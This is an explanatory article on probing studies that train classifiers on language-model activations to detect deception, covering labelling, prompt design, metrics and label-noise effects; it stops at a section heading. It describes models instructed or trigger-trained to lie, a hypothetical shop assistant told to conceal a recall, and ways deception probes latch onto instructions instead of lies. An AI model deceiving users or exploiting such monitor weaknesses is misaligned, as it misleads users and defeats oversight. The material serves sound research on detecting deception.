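# How experimental choices change the conclusions of probing studies on language models

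## What a probing experiment does and what it can claim

A language model turns text into long lists of numbers, transforms those numbers in stages, and turns the result back into text. Probing tests what information the intermediate numbers contain. A researcher chooses a property, such as whether a statement is true or whether the model is deceiving its user, and trains a small classifier, called a probe, to predict that property from the numbers. Training the probe does not change the language model. If the probe predicts well on examples it was not trained on, the numbers contain information about the property in a form simple enough for the probe to use.

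Language researchers began probing word vectors in 2015 and soon probed sentence encoders and translation systems for grammar. Alain and Bengio (2016), in *Understanding intermediate layers using linear classifier probes*, fitted a classifier to each layer of several image-recognition networks. Early papers tended to treat high accuracy as a finding about the model. In 2019, Hewitt and Liang used control tasks (random labels that a probe can only memorise) to show that some of the accuracy can come from the probe itself. Belinkov (2022) reviewed this and other doubts in *Probing Classifiers*. Researchers have since moved from probing for parts of speech to probing for truth and deception, where the same doubts apply.

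A probe's score reflects the whole experiment, not only the model. The conclusion can change with any of five choices: how the responses were produced, how they were labelled, which layer and tokens the activations come from, what form the probe has, and what score the researcher counts as a detection.

### Layers, tokens and activations

Language models process text as tokens, which are words or pieces of words. Nearly all current models are transformers, which are networks made of a stack of layers. Each token enters the stack as a vector, a list of numbers of fixed length. Every layer computes something from the current vectors and adds the result back to them. The running vector is called the residual stream. An activation is the vector that the model computes at one layer for one token.

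*Language-Switching Triggers Take a Latent Detour Through Language Models* (2026) reports that one such model, Gaperon, has 32 layers and a residual stream of 4,096 numbers. A 100-token reply therefore produces 3,200 activations, or about 13 million numbers, and a typical probe uses a tiny fraction of them.

The choice of which token to probe matters because activations at different tokens can contain different information. In models that predict the next token, information moves only from earlier tokens to later ones, so only the last token's activation can draw on the entire text. The model also predicts the next token from that position. For these reasons, many probes use the last token's activation as input.

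### One experiment from start to finish

Suppose a researcher wants a probe for deception. They write 400 conversations in which a customer asks a shop's AI assistant about a product, and in half of them the shop gives the model hidden instructions to conceal a safety recall. The model then writes its own replies (on-policy responses). The researcher could instead have given the model prewritten replies as if they were its own (forced responses), which allows closer control over the wording.

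Next, a person or a second language model reads each reply and labels it 1 for deceptive or 0 for honest. Labeling replies by the hidden instruction alone would be less reliable, because the model may ignore the instruction and mention the recall anyway.

The researcher runs every conversation through the model again and records activations, say at layer 20, averaged over the tokens of the reply. Each reply becomes a single vector *h* with a label. The researcher trains the probe on 300 of these and holds out 100. All conversations about one product should fall on the same side of that split, or the probe can score higher by recognising the product.

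The commonest probe is a logistic one:

*p* = sigmoid(*w*·*h* + *b*), where sigmoid(*z*) = 1 / (1 + e^(−*z*))

Here *w* is a vector of weights as long as *h*, the product *w*·*h* multiplies the two lists entry by entry and sums the results, and *b* is a single number. The output *p* lies between 0 and 1 and serves as the estimated probability of deception. A sum of 0 gives *p* = 0.5, a sum of 2 gives 0.88, and a sum of −2 gives 0.12. Training adjusts *w* and *b* to make the cross-entropy loss small:

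loss = −[*y* log *p* + (1 − *y*) log(1 − *p*)]

averaged over the training replies, with *y* as the label. For a deceptive reply, *p* = 0.88 costs 0.13 and *p* = 0.12 costs 2.13, so confident mistakes weigh heavily. Alain and Bengio used the version for many classes, softmax(*Wh* + *b*), in which the matrix *W* has one row per class. With two classes it reduces to the formula above, and *w* is the difference between the two rows.

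A simpler probe needs no training loop at all. The researcher averages the activations of the deceptive replies, averages those of the honest ones, and subtracts:

*d* = mean(*h* | deceptive) − mean(*h* | honest)

The score of a new reply is *d*·*h*. Both probes are linear, so each scores an activation by how far it lies along one direction, but their directions usually differ. Logistic training can make *w* give less weight to entries that vary a lot for unrelated reasons, while *d* includes every difference between the two averages. Neither method can separate deception from something else that always accompanied it in the training data. If the deceptive replies were also longer, the direction may well partly reflect length.

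The last two steps are scoring the held-out replies and setting a threshold. Ten invented scores are enough to show how the usual measures work.

| Reply | Label | Probe score |
|---|---|---|
| A | deceptive | 0.95 |
| B | deceptive | 0.90 |
| C | honest | 0.80 |
| D | deceptive | 0.70 |
| E | deceptive | 0.60 |
| F | honest | 0.45 |
| G | deceptive | 0.35 |
| H | honest | 0.30 |
| I | honest | 0.20 |
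| J | honest | 0.10 |

The true positive rate is the share of deceptive replies that score above the threshold, and the false positive rate is the share of honest replies that do. At a threshold of 0.5, the probe catches four of the five deceptive replies (A, B, D and E) and wrongly flags one of the five honest ones (C), so the true positive rate is 0.8 and the false positive rate is 0.2. Raising the threshold to 0.85 lowers the rates to 0.4 and 0, and a threshold of 0.32 raises them to 1.0 and 0.4.

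AUROC, the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve, does not require choosing a threshold. The curve plots the true positive rate against the false positive rate at every possible threshold. The area under it equals the probability that a random deceptive reply scores above a random honest one. Five deceptive and five honest replies make 25 pairs. A and B each score above all five honest replies, D and E each score above four, and G scores above three. The deceptive reply therefore scores higher in 21 of the 25 pairs, which gives an AUROC of 0.84, compared with 0.5 for guessing.

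Halving every score in the table leaves the replies in the same order, so the AUROC is still 0.84. But no reply reaches 0.5 any more, so both rates at that threshold drop to zero.

### Five conclusions from one score

Belinkov noted that the probing literature often used words such as "quality", "readability" and "usability" without defining them. A researcher who reports an AUROC of 0.84 could be making any of at least five separate claims.

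The most modest claim is that the property can be decoded from the activations. To support it, the probe's held-out score has to beat a sensible baseline, which should often be higher than 0.5. When Alain and Bengio probed an untrained digit-recognition network, its random layers alone reduced the probe's error from 8% to 2%. The larger danger is in how the researcher produced and labelled the responses, because these choices determine what differs between the classes. In the shop example, most deceptive replies follow an instruction to conceal something. A probe could score highly by detecting that instruction, and the researcher would mistake it for deception.

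Papers often go further and claim that the property appears at a certain depth, because the probe's score rises from layer to layer and then levels off. This claim depends most on the choice of layers and tokens, and also on the form of the probe. Alain and Bengio found that in ResNet-50, an image classifier, the probe's error fell from 99% at the input to 31% at the deepest block they probed. Deeper layers cannot contain more information about the image than the input did, since each one computes its output from what came before. The error fell because the information became easier for a linear classifier to use, and a more flexible probe might have succeeded at an earlier layer. The curve can also be too flat to show where the property appears. In *Emergent Vision-Shaped Thinking in Text-Only Reasoning through Multimodal Training* (2026), a probe on the image-and-text model Chameleon-7B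 was informative from layer 0 to layer 15, while changing the activations had its largest effect at layer 5.

To claim that one direction carries the property across settings, the researcher must keep the *w* from the shop conversations fixed and use it to score replies from a very different setting, such as one where a model lies about its exam results. Training a new probe on the new replies would only show that the property is decodable there too, possibly along another direction. The result also depends on how the researcher produced the training responses, because a direction trained on a narrower range of situations can pick up more of their peculiarities. Bartoszcze, Munshi and colleagues (2025), in *Representation Engineering for Large-Language Models*, a survey of methods for reading and editing activations, warn that probes often capture features of the sample and then fail to generalise.

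If a probe scores 0.84 on a small model and 0.91 on a large one, any experimental choice that happens to suit one model better can produce the gap. The choice of layer is the plainest example, since layer 20 is nearly two thirds of the way up a 32-layer model but a quarter of the way up an 80-layer one. The form of the probe is nearly as plain an example. Ferreira, Rozanova and colleagues (2021), in *Does My Representation Capture X?*, advised researchers to compare vectors of equal length where possible, because shorter vectors can reach their best accuracy with a simpler probe and so look better than they are. They also put more trust in a difference that holds over a range of probe complexities.

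The remaining, practical claim is that the probe works as a detector. The threshold matters most for this claim, and a monitor that checks thousands of replies a day also needs a very low false positive rate. The labels matter next, since both rates are measured against them. Ranking examples well is not enough, as the halved scores showed, and the same problem occurs in real data. Sharma, Dawes and Raval (2026), in *Dissociating Decodability and Causal Use in Bracket-Sequence Transformers*, trained small transformers to close nested brackets and probed them for nesting depth. On strings unlike those in training, the probe's estimates still tended to rise with the true depth, but the values were badly off, so a threshold set on the training data would be of little use.

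### Why decodable information may go unused

None of the five claims is that the model uses the information, and the design of a probing experiment does not support that conclusion. The probe sits outside the model and never affects it, so the model would produce the same text whether the probe succeeded or failed.

Information can be in a model's activations simply because it came in with the input. In *Probing the Probing Paradigm*, Ravichander, Belinkov and Hovy (2020) trained models to judge whether one sentence follows from another, using only past-tense sentence pairs, so tense could not help with the task. A probe still recovered the tense of new sentences from one of these models with about 83% accuracy, compared with 50% for guessing, and did no better on a model trained on mixed tenses. Much of the information came from the pretrained word vectors the models started with. In a further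 experiment with random starting vectors, accuracy fell to between 60% and 63%.

The direct test is to remove the information and see what happens. For a single direction *w*, the researcher replaces each activation by

*h*′ = *h* − (*w*·*h* / *w*·*w*) *w*

after which *w*·*h*′ = 0 and the old probe has nothing left to work with. Information usually lies along several directions, so Elazar, Ravfogel and colleagues (2020), in *Amnesic Probing*, repeated the step on BERT, an early language model, until a new linear probe did hardly better than always guessing the commonest label. A probe could tell whether a word begins a phrase with 85% accuracy, against 59% for that guess. Removing the information left BERT's word prediction at 94.2%, where it had been 94.0%. For fine-grained parts of speech the probe's accuracy was similar, at 89.5%, but removal cut word prediction from 94.1% to 12.3%. Some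 of that damage came from removing so many directions, since an equal number of random ones brought the figure down to 56.5%. Still, two probes with similar scores had found information of completely different importance to the model's predictions. Elazar and colleagues intervened late in the network, and they allowed that phrase boundaries may have done their work in earlier layers.

Recent experiments find the same gap between what a probe can decode and what a model uses. In the bracket transformers of Sharma and colleagues, removing the decoded depth directions did not reduce accuracy on the harder versions of the task. Blocking the single attention link from a closing bracket to its matching opening bracket cut accuracy by 97 percentage points, while blocking a random link cut it by about one. But these models have only two layers. Further interventions also indicated that the decoded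 directions help compute the link between matching brackets, so calling them unused would be too strong.

Tiwari, Davis and colleagues (2026), in *Decodability is Not Causality*, studied a truth probe on Gemma-2-9B-Instruct while the model was instructed to answer True/False questions deceptively. They used a sparse autoencoder, a second network that rewrites an activation as a sum of many features. Of the 100 features that lined up best with the probe's direction, only 12 were also among the 100 to which the model's answer was most sensitive. Removing features in both groups changed between 13% and 27% of the answers, depending on how many were removed. Removing features that mattered only to the probe changed 6%, and removing random features changed 1%. On statements that weren't used to rank the features, the gap was smaller, with 12% of answers changed for the shared features and 8.5%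 for the probe-only ones. This probe's direction therefore mixed features that drive the answer with features that mostly do not, and its weights alone were not enough to tell them apart.

A probe that picks up a by-product of deception may be good enough for a detector, since it will detect deceptive replies as long as the by-product accompanies them. Someone who wants to explain why the model deceives, or to stop it by editing its activations, also needs an intervention experiment.

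Conversely, a poor probe score does not show that an activation has no effect on the model's output. *Causality ≠ Decodability, and Vice Versa* (2025) describes image models that count objects. Swapping the middle-layer activations at the objects' positions changed the model's count, even though probes could recover little about the count from those activations.

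## How prompts and responses are produced

Every way of collecting examples risks making the classes differ in something besides the property studied, as the hidden instruction did in the shop example. The extra difference depends on who wrote the reply and what prompted it.

### Replies the model writes itself

On-policy replies are the natural choice for training a monitor, since the monitor will later be used on text from the same model. The most strictly on-policy replies are answers to ordinary questions, with nothing in the prompt that invites a lie. Lies are likely to be rare among these replies and may be concentrated in a few topics. For example, if a model lies mostly about its own abilities, most of the deceptive examples will be about AI, and a probe can score well by recognising that topic.

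Researchers get more lies by writing scenarios that give the model a reason to lie. MASK, a benchmark of 1,000 examples, uses prompts that put the model under pressure and separate prompts to elicit its beliefs. If the honest examples come from conversations without pressure, the probe can learn to detect pressure instead of lying. Drawing both honest and dishonest examples from conversations with pressure prevents this, although the scenarios in which the model lied may still differ from those in which it didn't.

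It is even easier to tell the model to lie. In *Pressure-Testing Deception Probes in LLMs*, Kumar (2026) had four Gemma 3 models of 1 to 27 billion parameters answer 1,000 factual questions under honest and deceptive system prompts. At the best layer, the probes reached an AUROC of at least 0.998. But in 29% to 41% of the examples labeled deceptive, the model had given the correct answer anyway, and the probes did about as well on those. On the largest model, the probe scored 1.000 on the real lies and 0.998 on the correct answers. The probe was therefore detecting something that came with the prompt even when the model didn't lie. Kumar points out that this might still have been an intention to deceive, because a model could try to lie and fail, but these data can't distinguish that from some other effect of the prompt.

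Kumar also trained a classifier on the text alone, using weighted word counts (TF-IDF). Its AUROC, inferred from the reported gaps between the two classifiers, was roughly 0.48 to 0.56, which is close to guessing, so the words in the replies probably contain no obvious giveaway. The activation classifier could still be relying on the system prompt, because the activations at every reply token can carry information from it. The text classifier presumably never saw the system prompts, since with them it would almost certainly have done better.

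Instructions can also change the style of a reply. When Kumar told the models to answer in one of eight styles, such as a pirate, poet or robot, the probe's average AUROC on the 27-billion-parameter model fell to 0.485. A probe trained with four of the styles added scored 0.983 on the other four, but Kumar had also moved the probe from layer 27 to layer 34. At layer 34, a probe trained without the added styles already averaged 0.921 on those same four, so the extra training data account for only 0.062 of the improvement.

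One way to stop a probe from reading the instruction is to withhold it. *Audits Need Access, Data, and Compute. But How Much?* (2026) gives its lie-detection probe the user's query and the reply but not the system prompt. If the model has to process the reply again without the system prompt, its activations will differ from those it had when it generated the reply. The reply's wording may also still contain traces of the instruction.

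Another option is to train the model to lie in response to a trigger. *Confidently Deceptive* (2026) includes a version of Gemma-3-27B that gives false answers after triggers such as a greeting, without any instruction to lie. If only the deceptive class contains the greeting, the probe may learn to detect greetings.

*Asymmetries in Spontaneous and Instructed Deception* (2026) tests how closely instructed deception resembles spontaneous deception. It compares the directions found in the two settings by their cosine, which is 1 for identical directions and 0 for unrelated ones. The cosine was 0.519 for fabrication and 0.435 for omission, compared with 0.011 by chance, so the directions overlap considerably. But probes trained on instructed replies to distinguish types of deception did no better than chance on spontaneous ones.

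### Forced responses

The price of controlling the wording with forced responses is that the model did not choose to say any of it.

Researchers can use that control in two ways. They can keep the prompt fixed and insert either an honest or a deceptive text. DolusChat, a collection of 65,000 examples, takes this approach. Each example has a system prompt containing some facts, a user's question, and a truthful and a deceptive reply that people or commercial models wrote in advance. Because both replies follow the same prompt, the probe cannot use the prompt to tell them apart, but the replies may differ in length, confidence or level of detail, and the probe can use any of these. Alternatively, researchers can insert the same text after two different prompts. The wording and length are then identical, so any difference the probe finds must come from the prompt or from how the prompt affects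 the model's processing of the text.

In *Scaling Trends for Lie Detector Oversight in Preference Learning*, Hollinsworth, Dombrowski and colleagues (2026) suspected that activations when a model chooses to lie might differ from those when it copies a lie. They built a second version of DolusChat in which the model under study wrote both replies. They prompted it for a truthful and a deceptive answer, then rejected samples that failed a judge model's check. About 90% of the prompts yielded a usable pair. Hollinsworth and colleagues don't call these data strictly on-policy, since the model needed prompting to lie and the judge discarded some of what it wrote. The loss of the other 10% also matters if those are prompts on which the model lies badly or refuses to lie.

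There is little direct evidence that a model's own text is better training material. *Building Better Activation Oracles* (2026) reports a comparison for activation oracles, which are language models trained to answer questions about another model's activations. Replacing web text in the training data with the studied model's own reasoning raised a chance-adjusted score from 0.244 to 0.274, averaged over three training runs. The gain is modest and was measured on activation oracles rather than probes. The replacement also changed the genre of the text along with its author.

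For some properties, text the model did not write is the right training data. *Activation Probes Are Reliable With a Handful of Positive Examples* (2026) trains one probe on emails to detect spam and another on Llama-3.3-70B's own MASK replies to detect dishonesty. A spam filter is always applied to other people's writing, so training it on such writing has no drawback.

### Temperature and repeated samples

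A model that writes its own reply picks each token at random from a probability distribution, and the temperature *T* controls how strongly it favours the likeliest tokens:

*P*(token *i*) = e^(*zᵢ*/*T*) / Σⱼ e^(*zⱼ*/*T*)

Here *zᵢ* is the model's score for token *i*. If there are only two candidate tokens and their scores differ by two points, the model picks the higher-scoring one with probability 0.88 at *T* = 1, 0.98 at *T* = 0.5 and 0.73 at *T* = 2. As *T* approaches zero, the probability of picking the highest-scoring token approaches 1.

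Temperature affects a probe only through the text, because the model's activations on a given reply are the same whatever temperature produced it. A low temperature gives typical replies with little variety, and a high one gives unusual wording and more mistakes. If the two classes are generated at different temperatures, the probe can learn to recognise unusual text. Using the same temperature for both doesn't quite remove the problem, because the instruction itself may make the model more or less certain of its next word. *Confidently Deceptive* found that some instructions to state falsehoods shifted this certainty, though the direction varied between models. The probes in Kumar's data did not rely on such shifts, since removing whatever a measure of the model's uncertainty could explain changed the AUROC by at most 0.004.

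The number of samples per prompt probably deserves more attention than the temperature. Suppose a model lies in 30% of its replies to a certain prompt. A researcher who takes one sample has a 70% chance of seeing an honest reply and labeling the prompt "honest". With ten samples, the chance of seeing at least one lie is 1 − 0.7¹⁰, or about 97%. Honest and deceptive replies to the same prompt make a very good comparison because they share the same topic and instruction.

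Comparing replies to the same prompt also limits which token positions a probe can use. The activation at the last prompt token is the same for all ten replies, so a probe there gives them all the same score and has a within-prompt AUROC of exactly 0.5. In *Asymmetries in Spontaneous and Instructed Deception*, probes for spontaneous deception did poorly at that token even when trained and tested in the same setting.

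Repeated sampling has two drawbacks. Only prompts that produce both kinds of reply contribute to the comparison, so the data come to consist of borderline cases. And ten replies to one prompt resemble each other, which makes the dataset smaller than it looks. With *m* replies per prompt and a correlation *r* between them, *n* replies carry about as much information as

*n* / (1 + (*m* − 1)*r*)

independent ones. For 400 replies, ten from each of 40 prompts, a correlation of 0.5 leaves the equivalent of 73. All ten also have to go on the same side of the split between training and test data.

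### The instruction-pair method step by step

The instruction-pair method combines forced responses with instructions. Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues introduced it for deception probes in 2025, with strong detection results on several test sets. *One Probe Won't Catch Them All* (Natarajan, Jain and colleagues, 2026) built on it.

1. Take a short factual statement, such as "The blue whale is the largest mammal on Earth".
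2. Insert it as the model's reply in two conversations. The system prompt of one asks the model to pretend to be an honest person making statements about the world, and the other asks for a deceptive person.
3. Run the model on both conversations and record the activations at one layer for the tokens of the reply.
4. Discard the last five tokens.
5. Train a logistic probe to predict which system prompt came first.
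6. Use the probe to score replies that the model wrote itself in much richer scenarios.

Natarajan and colleagues dropped the last five tokens because a statement usually becomes true or false near its end. After "The blue whale is the", the next word could still be "largest" or "smallest". They wanted the probe to learn how the prompt had shaped the model's state before the statement became true or false, without information about whether the finished statement was true.

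Excluding the final tokens guards against a probe learning whether the statement fits the prompt. The same statement appears in both classes, so its truth alone cannot separate them, but its truth combined with the prompt could. If the prompt tells the model to deceive, a reply containing the true answer "largest" breaks the instructions, while the same word fits the honest prompt. A probe that saw the final tokens could learn this mismatch, and on real replies it might detect disobedience instead of deception.

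With the ending gone, the classes differ only in the system prompt and its effects on the model. Jayabahu (2026), in *The Truth Was Never Gone*, tested what a high score means in that case. In his game, the system prompt gives the model a secret value, 0 or 1, to report truthfully to an ally and falsely to a rival. For this test he inserted replies that named no value, so no reply could be a lie. Probes still distinguished the honest instruction from the deceptive one with an AUROC of 0.989 to 1.000. On game rounds and instruction wordings both absent from training, the AUROC was between 0.66 and 0.95. A probe can therefore pass the method's own test on data that contain no lies.

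When the model writes its own answers, the instruction and the lie can also part ways. Jayabahu gives the rate at which they agree, for equal numbers of honest and deceptive prompts in situations where the deceptive prompt calls for a lie:

agreement = ½[(1 − *d*ₕ) + *d*_d]

where *d*ₕ is the share of lies under the honest instruction and *d*_d the share under the deceptive one. Llama-3.1-8B lied 11.8% and 68.8% of the time, so the agreement was 78.5%. Gemma-2-9B obeyed both instructions every time. Its agreement was 100%, and no test on those replies could show whether a probe had learned the lie or the instruction.

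### What 2,000 probes showed

Natarajan and colleagues tested which part of the instruction-pair method matters most. They had the language model Claude Sonnet 4.5 write 57 pairs of system prompts. Sixteen pairs targeted types of deception such as bluffing, concealment and overt lies, seven were controls for other behaviours such as joking, and 34 varied the wording of a general contrast between honesty and dishonesty. They trained 2,000 probes for Gemma 2 9B on different combinations of prompt pair, set of facts, layer (20, 25 or 31) and choice of tokens. All the probes scored the same 150 replies, 50 from each of three deception datasets. Gemma had written these replies itself, at a temperature of 1.

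An analysis of variance divides the spread in the resulting AUROCs among the four choices. The share of one choice, say the prompt, is

share = Σ *n*_g (*m*_g − *m*)² / Σ (*aᵢ* − *m*)²

where *aᵢ* is the AUROC of probe *i*, *m* is the average over all probes, and *m*_g is the average over the *n*_g probes that used prompt pair *g*.

| Choice | Gemma 2 9B | Llama 3.3 70B |
|---|---|---|
| System prompt | 70.6% | 71.0% |
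| Layer | 2.7% | 5.8% |
| Training facts | 2.5% | 4.5% |
| Token selection | 0.6% | 0.3% |

On Gemma, the remaining 23.6% was unexplained.

Natarajan and colleagues then fixed the layer at 20 and compared prompts on ten datasets. The default prompt pair gave a mean AUROC of 0.689. The pair with the best average on the 150 validation replies gave 0.721. Choosing the best of the deception-type prompts separately for each dataset gave 0.797.

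The largest gain came on the part of MASK that tests lies about known facts, where the AUROC rose from 0.374 with the default prompt to 0.697 with a prompt about giving the convenient answer under pressure. A score of 0.374 is worse than guessing, so the default probe tended to rank honest replies as more deceptive than lies. In one example, the model plays a Boeing spokesperson whose instructions allow it to omit or play down information, and an airline executive asks whether Boeing knew about software faults in the 737 MAX. The default probe flagged the truthful answer as deceptive, perhaps because telling the truth went against the role. Reversing the default probe's scores would have given an AUROC of 0.626, so more than two thirds of the gain comes from correcting the direction of the scores.

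### What the variance shares depend on

Each share in the table depends on how widely the researchers varied that choice, so the shares don't show that the prompt matters and the layer hardly does.

Suppose that changing the prompt moves the AUROC up or down by 0.15, and changing the layer moves it by 0.03. The variances are 0.0225 and 0.0009, so the prompt accounts for 96% of the total. If the study included layers that differ more, so that the layer also moved the AUROC by 0.15, the prompt's share would drop to 50% even though its effect was unchanged.

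Natarajan and colleagues compared three of Gemma 2 9B's 42 layers, all between about half and three quarters of the way up. Layers outside that range can give very different results. When Jayabahu had the same model family work out a yes-or-no fact from its prompt, a probe for that fact was at chance through layer 16 and later reached 1.000. Kumar's move from layer 27 to 34 suggests that even nearby layers can differ. The prompts, by contrast, covered a very wide range. If the analysis included the seven control pairs, some of its probes had learned to detect jokes or role-play, and their poor scores on deception would have inflated the prompt's share.

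The small share for the training facts can be explained by the method, which puts the same facts in both classes and so gave content little chance to matter, whatever the probe learned. This explanation is simpler than that of Natarajan and colleagues, who take the small share as a sign that their probes capture the intent to deceive and not the content of what the model says. The tiny share for token selection is more informative, because one of the five options used only the formatting tokens of the chat template. If that option did about as well as the others, the difference between the prompts can be read without the words of the statement, as one would expect of a probe that detects an instruction.

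Changing the prompt also changes the probe trained under it, so the prompt's large effect need not reflect any change in how the model represents deception. Jayabahu tested 14 wordings of the instruction to lie to rivals on Llama-3.1-8B. When a new probe for the secret value was trained on the truthful answers under each wording, scores on the lies ranged from 0.080 to 1.000. A fixed probe trained under a reference wording scored between 0.875 and 1.000 on the same 14 variants, so most of the spread came from retraining.

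The figure of 0.797 needs a different correction because, for each dataset, Natarajan and colleagues ran all 16 deception-type probes and reported the best one's score on the same data. Part of that probe's lead is therefore due to chance. On a dataset of about 200 replies, an AUROC near 0.60 has a sampling error of roughly 0.04. If all 16 probes had a true AUROC of 0.60 and independent errors, the best would score about 0.67 on average. The real probes' scores were often correlated, so the inflation should be smaller.

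Natarajan and colleagues acknowledged this and checked it by choosing the winner on one half of each dataset and ranking the probes again on the other half. The winner came first again in 45% of cases, compared with 6.25% expected by chance. On the MASK known-facts data, the same probe won in nine of ten random splits, so the advantage of a matched prompt is probably real on that dataset. However, the check compares only ranks, so it does not give a corrected value for 0.797. Someone monitoring a new kind of deception also would not know in advance which of the 16 probes to use. On synthetic data for each deception type, the matching probe ranked in the top three in 8 of 16 cases.

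All 2,000 probes were trained on forced responses, so they can't be used to compare forced with on-policy training data. For reference, Natarajan and colleagues also trained separate probes on 80% of each evaluation dataset and tested them on the rest. These scored at least 0.993 on nine of the ten datasets. The activations evidently contained enough information to separate the classes, though these probes could also rely on quirks of the dataset they were trained on.

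### One instruction for both classes

The instruction-pair method holds the statement fixed and changes the instruction. *Caught in the Act* (Boxo, Yoo and colleagues, 2025) instead kept the instructions nearly the same and changed the answer the model had to defend. The study took multiple-choice questions from MMLU, a broad test of academic and professional knowledge, and reduced each to two options. It then asked the model to write a short, persuasive argument for a named option. Arguments for the right option counted as non-deceptive, and arguments for the wrong one counted as deceptive. In both cases, the instructions allowed the model to put persuasiveness ahead of accuracy and told it not to mention the other option. A second language model checked that each argument supported its assigned option.

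The probes read the final token of each argument. They performed at chance on the smallest models, with 1.5 billion parameters, and reached 70% to 80% accuracy on models with 7 billion or more. Accuracy exceeded 90% on versions trained for step-by-step reasoning.

The classes differ in content, with the model defending a false claim in one and a true claim in the other. No probe could get these scores by spotting the word "deceptive" in a prompt, but it could learn whether the model represents the option as wrong, or simply whether the argument is strained. A debater assigned to defend a false claim produces both signals without deceiving anyone, and Boxo and colleagues doubt that asking for incorrect arguments captures true deception.

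The same ambiguity affects the trend with model size. A small model that doesn't know the answer may process both arguments in much the same way, leaving no difference for the probe to detect. Smaller models also followed the instructions less well, and all the models did worse when they had to argue for the wrong option. Larger models may therefore have produced cleaner examples, regardless of whether their representation of deception changed.

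A classifier trained only on the text would show how much of the probes' accuracy could come from the wording alone. Boxo and colleagues compared their probes with two text-only judges, GPT-4o and GPT-4o-mini, which read the question and the argument and decided whether the argument was deceptive. But the judges relied on their existing concept of deception. Unlike the probes, which trained on hundreds of labelled examples, they had no opportunity to learn, for instance, that arguments for wrong options tend to be vaguer or to use certain phrases. Boxo and colleagues report no text classifier trained on the same labels.

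Such a control takes little work. *Detecting High-Stakes Interactions with Activation Probes* (2025) compares its probes for high-stakes conversations with a TF-IDF classifier trained on the same kind of synthetic conversations. The classifier did significantly worse than the probe on the evaluation datasets, so simple word statistics could not account for the probe's performance. They might still account for the probe results in *Caught in the Act*.

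## How responses are labelled

After the model replies, researchers decide which replies belong in the positive class, which they call "hallucinations", "lies" or "deception". They use different tests for this, and one reply can be positive on some tests and negative on others.

### Four labels for one reply

Suppose a customer asks a shop's AI assistant whether the manufacturer ever recalled a certain heater, and the model says it did not. The recall happened last week, but the model's training data and the researcher's answer key both predate it. The shop's system prompt tells the model to hide any product faults.

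| Test | Result | Label |
|---|---|---|
| Is the reply false? | Yes, the recall came last week | 1 |
| Does it differ from the reference answer? | No, the key lists no recall | 0 |
| Does it contradict the model's own belief? | No, the model gives the same answer without the shop's instruction | 0 |
| Did the model write it under an instruction to deceive? | Yes | 1 |

The right label depends on what the probe is for. A detector of factual errors requires labels for whether replies are false. Checking each reply against the world takes a lot of work, so researchers usually compare replies with reference answers, which may be incomplete or out of date. A lie detector requires labels that reflect what the model believed. Researchers can easily label replies by the instruction they gave the model, but these labels are unreliable when the model disobeys the instruction or fails to carry it out,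 as often happened in Kumar's data.

Belief is the hardest of the four to label. *The MASK Benchmark* (Ren, Agarwal and colleagues, 2025) defines a lie as a statement that differs from the model's belief, made so that someone will accept it as true. It defines inaccuracy as a belief that differs from the facts. To find the belief, the researchers ask the model about the same proposition three times without any pressure to lie, and they add two indirect questions if the proposition has only two possible values. If the answers are inconsistent or the model lacks the knowledge, they record "no belief". A judge model then converts each reply into a value for the proposition, such as a poverty rate of 11.4%, and a program compares the values. The researchers had found it unreliable to ask a judge directly whether the statement matched the belief.

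Labelling responses for honesty instead of accuracy can reverse a conclusion. Across 27 models, Ren and colleagues found that models trained with more computation tended to be more accurate (rank correlation 0.87) but less honest (−0.60). Part of the fall in honesty may come from the scoring, because honesty is one minus the share of lies and a model with no consistent belief cannot lie. Small models probably have fewer consistent beliefs to contradict.

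The belief label also has limits. Ren and colleagues wrote scenarios, such as drafting a press statement, in which a false reply would plausibly mislead someone, but they do not check the intention behind each reply. A model that gave the same false answer under neutral questioning would count as honest, whatever it "really" believed.

### How random label errors lower a score

Any labelling method will mislabel some replies. Let *a* be the share of labelled positives that are truly negative, and *b* the share of labelled negatives that are truly positive. Assume for now that the errors are independent of the probe's score within each true class, so mislabelled lies score no higher or lower than other lies, and likewise for honest replies.

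AUROC compares a random positive with a random negative. Either label may be wrong, so each labelled pair has four possible combinations of true labels. *A* denotes the true AUROC.

| Labelled positive is truly | Labelled negative is truly | Probability of this pair | Chance that the labelled positive scores higher |
|---|---|---|---|
| positive | negative | (1 − *a*)(1 − *b*) | *A* |
| positive | positive | (1 − *a*)*b* | 0.5 |
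| negative | negative | *a*(1 − *b*) | 0.5 |
| negative | positive | *ab* | 1 − *A* |

Two replies of the same true class are equally likely to come out in either order, which gives the 0.5 in the middle rows. Multiplying each probability by its chance and adding up gives

observed AUROC = (1 − *a*)(1 − *b*)*A* + 0.5[(1 − *a*)*b* + *a*(1 − *b*)] + *ab*(1 − *A*)

Now replace *A* with 0.5 + (*A* − 0.5). The four probabilities sum to 1, so the constant parts add up to 0.5. What remains is (*A* − 0.5) times (1 − *a*)(1 − *b*) − *ab*, which simplifies to 1 − *a* − *b*:

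observed AUROC = 0.5 + (1 − *a* − *b*)(*A* − 0.5)

If the true AUROC is 0.90, *a* = 0.2 and *b* = 0.1, the observed AUROC is 0.5 + 0.7 × 0.4 = 0.78. *Revisiting Uncertainty Quantification Evaluation in Language Models* (Santilli, Goliński and colleagues, 2025) derives the same four-part sum. The compact form follows from a more general result in *On Symmetric Losses for Learning from Corrupted Labels* (Charoenphakdee, Lee and Sugiyama, 2019).

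Errors of this kind shrink the distance between every probe's AUROC and 0.5 by the same factor. A second probe with a true AUROC of 0.80 would drop to 0.71 on the same labels, so the better probe would still score higher, but by 0.07 instead of 0.10. Even a perfect probe would score only 0.85. Apart from sampling noise, the ranking of the probes stays the same as long as *a* + *b* is below 1.

The shares *a* and *b* differ from the labeller's error rates because they also depend on how common lies are. Suppose a judge model mislabels 10% of lies and 10% of honest replies, and only 50 of 1,000 replies are lies. It flags 45 lies and 95 honest replies, so *a* is 95/140, or 68%. Among the 860 replies it passes, five are lies, so *b* is 0.6%. A probe with a true AUROC of 0.90 would appear to score 0.63. On a balanced dataset, the same judge would give *a* = *b* = 0.1 and an observed score of 0.82.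 A probe can therefore look much worse on natural replies, where lies are rare, only because a larger share of the replies labelled as lies are honest.

The formula covers the labels used for testing, but errors in the training labels can also change the probe. Charoenphakdee and colleagues proved that random errors leave the best-ranking classifier unchanged if the loss is symmetric, meaning that an example's losses under the two possible labels add up to the same constant for every example. The cross-entropy loss of a logistic probe is not symmetric. A reply with a sum *w*·*h* + *b* of 0 (*b* is the probe's constant) has a loss of 0.69 under either label, while one with a sum of 4 has a loss of 0.02 under one label and 4.02 under the other. Training therefore penalises the probe heavily when it gives a mislabelled reply a large sum with the correct sign, and may shift the probe's direction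 to avoid the penalty.

### How errors that follow length can raise a score

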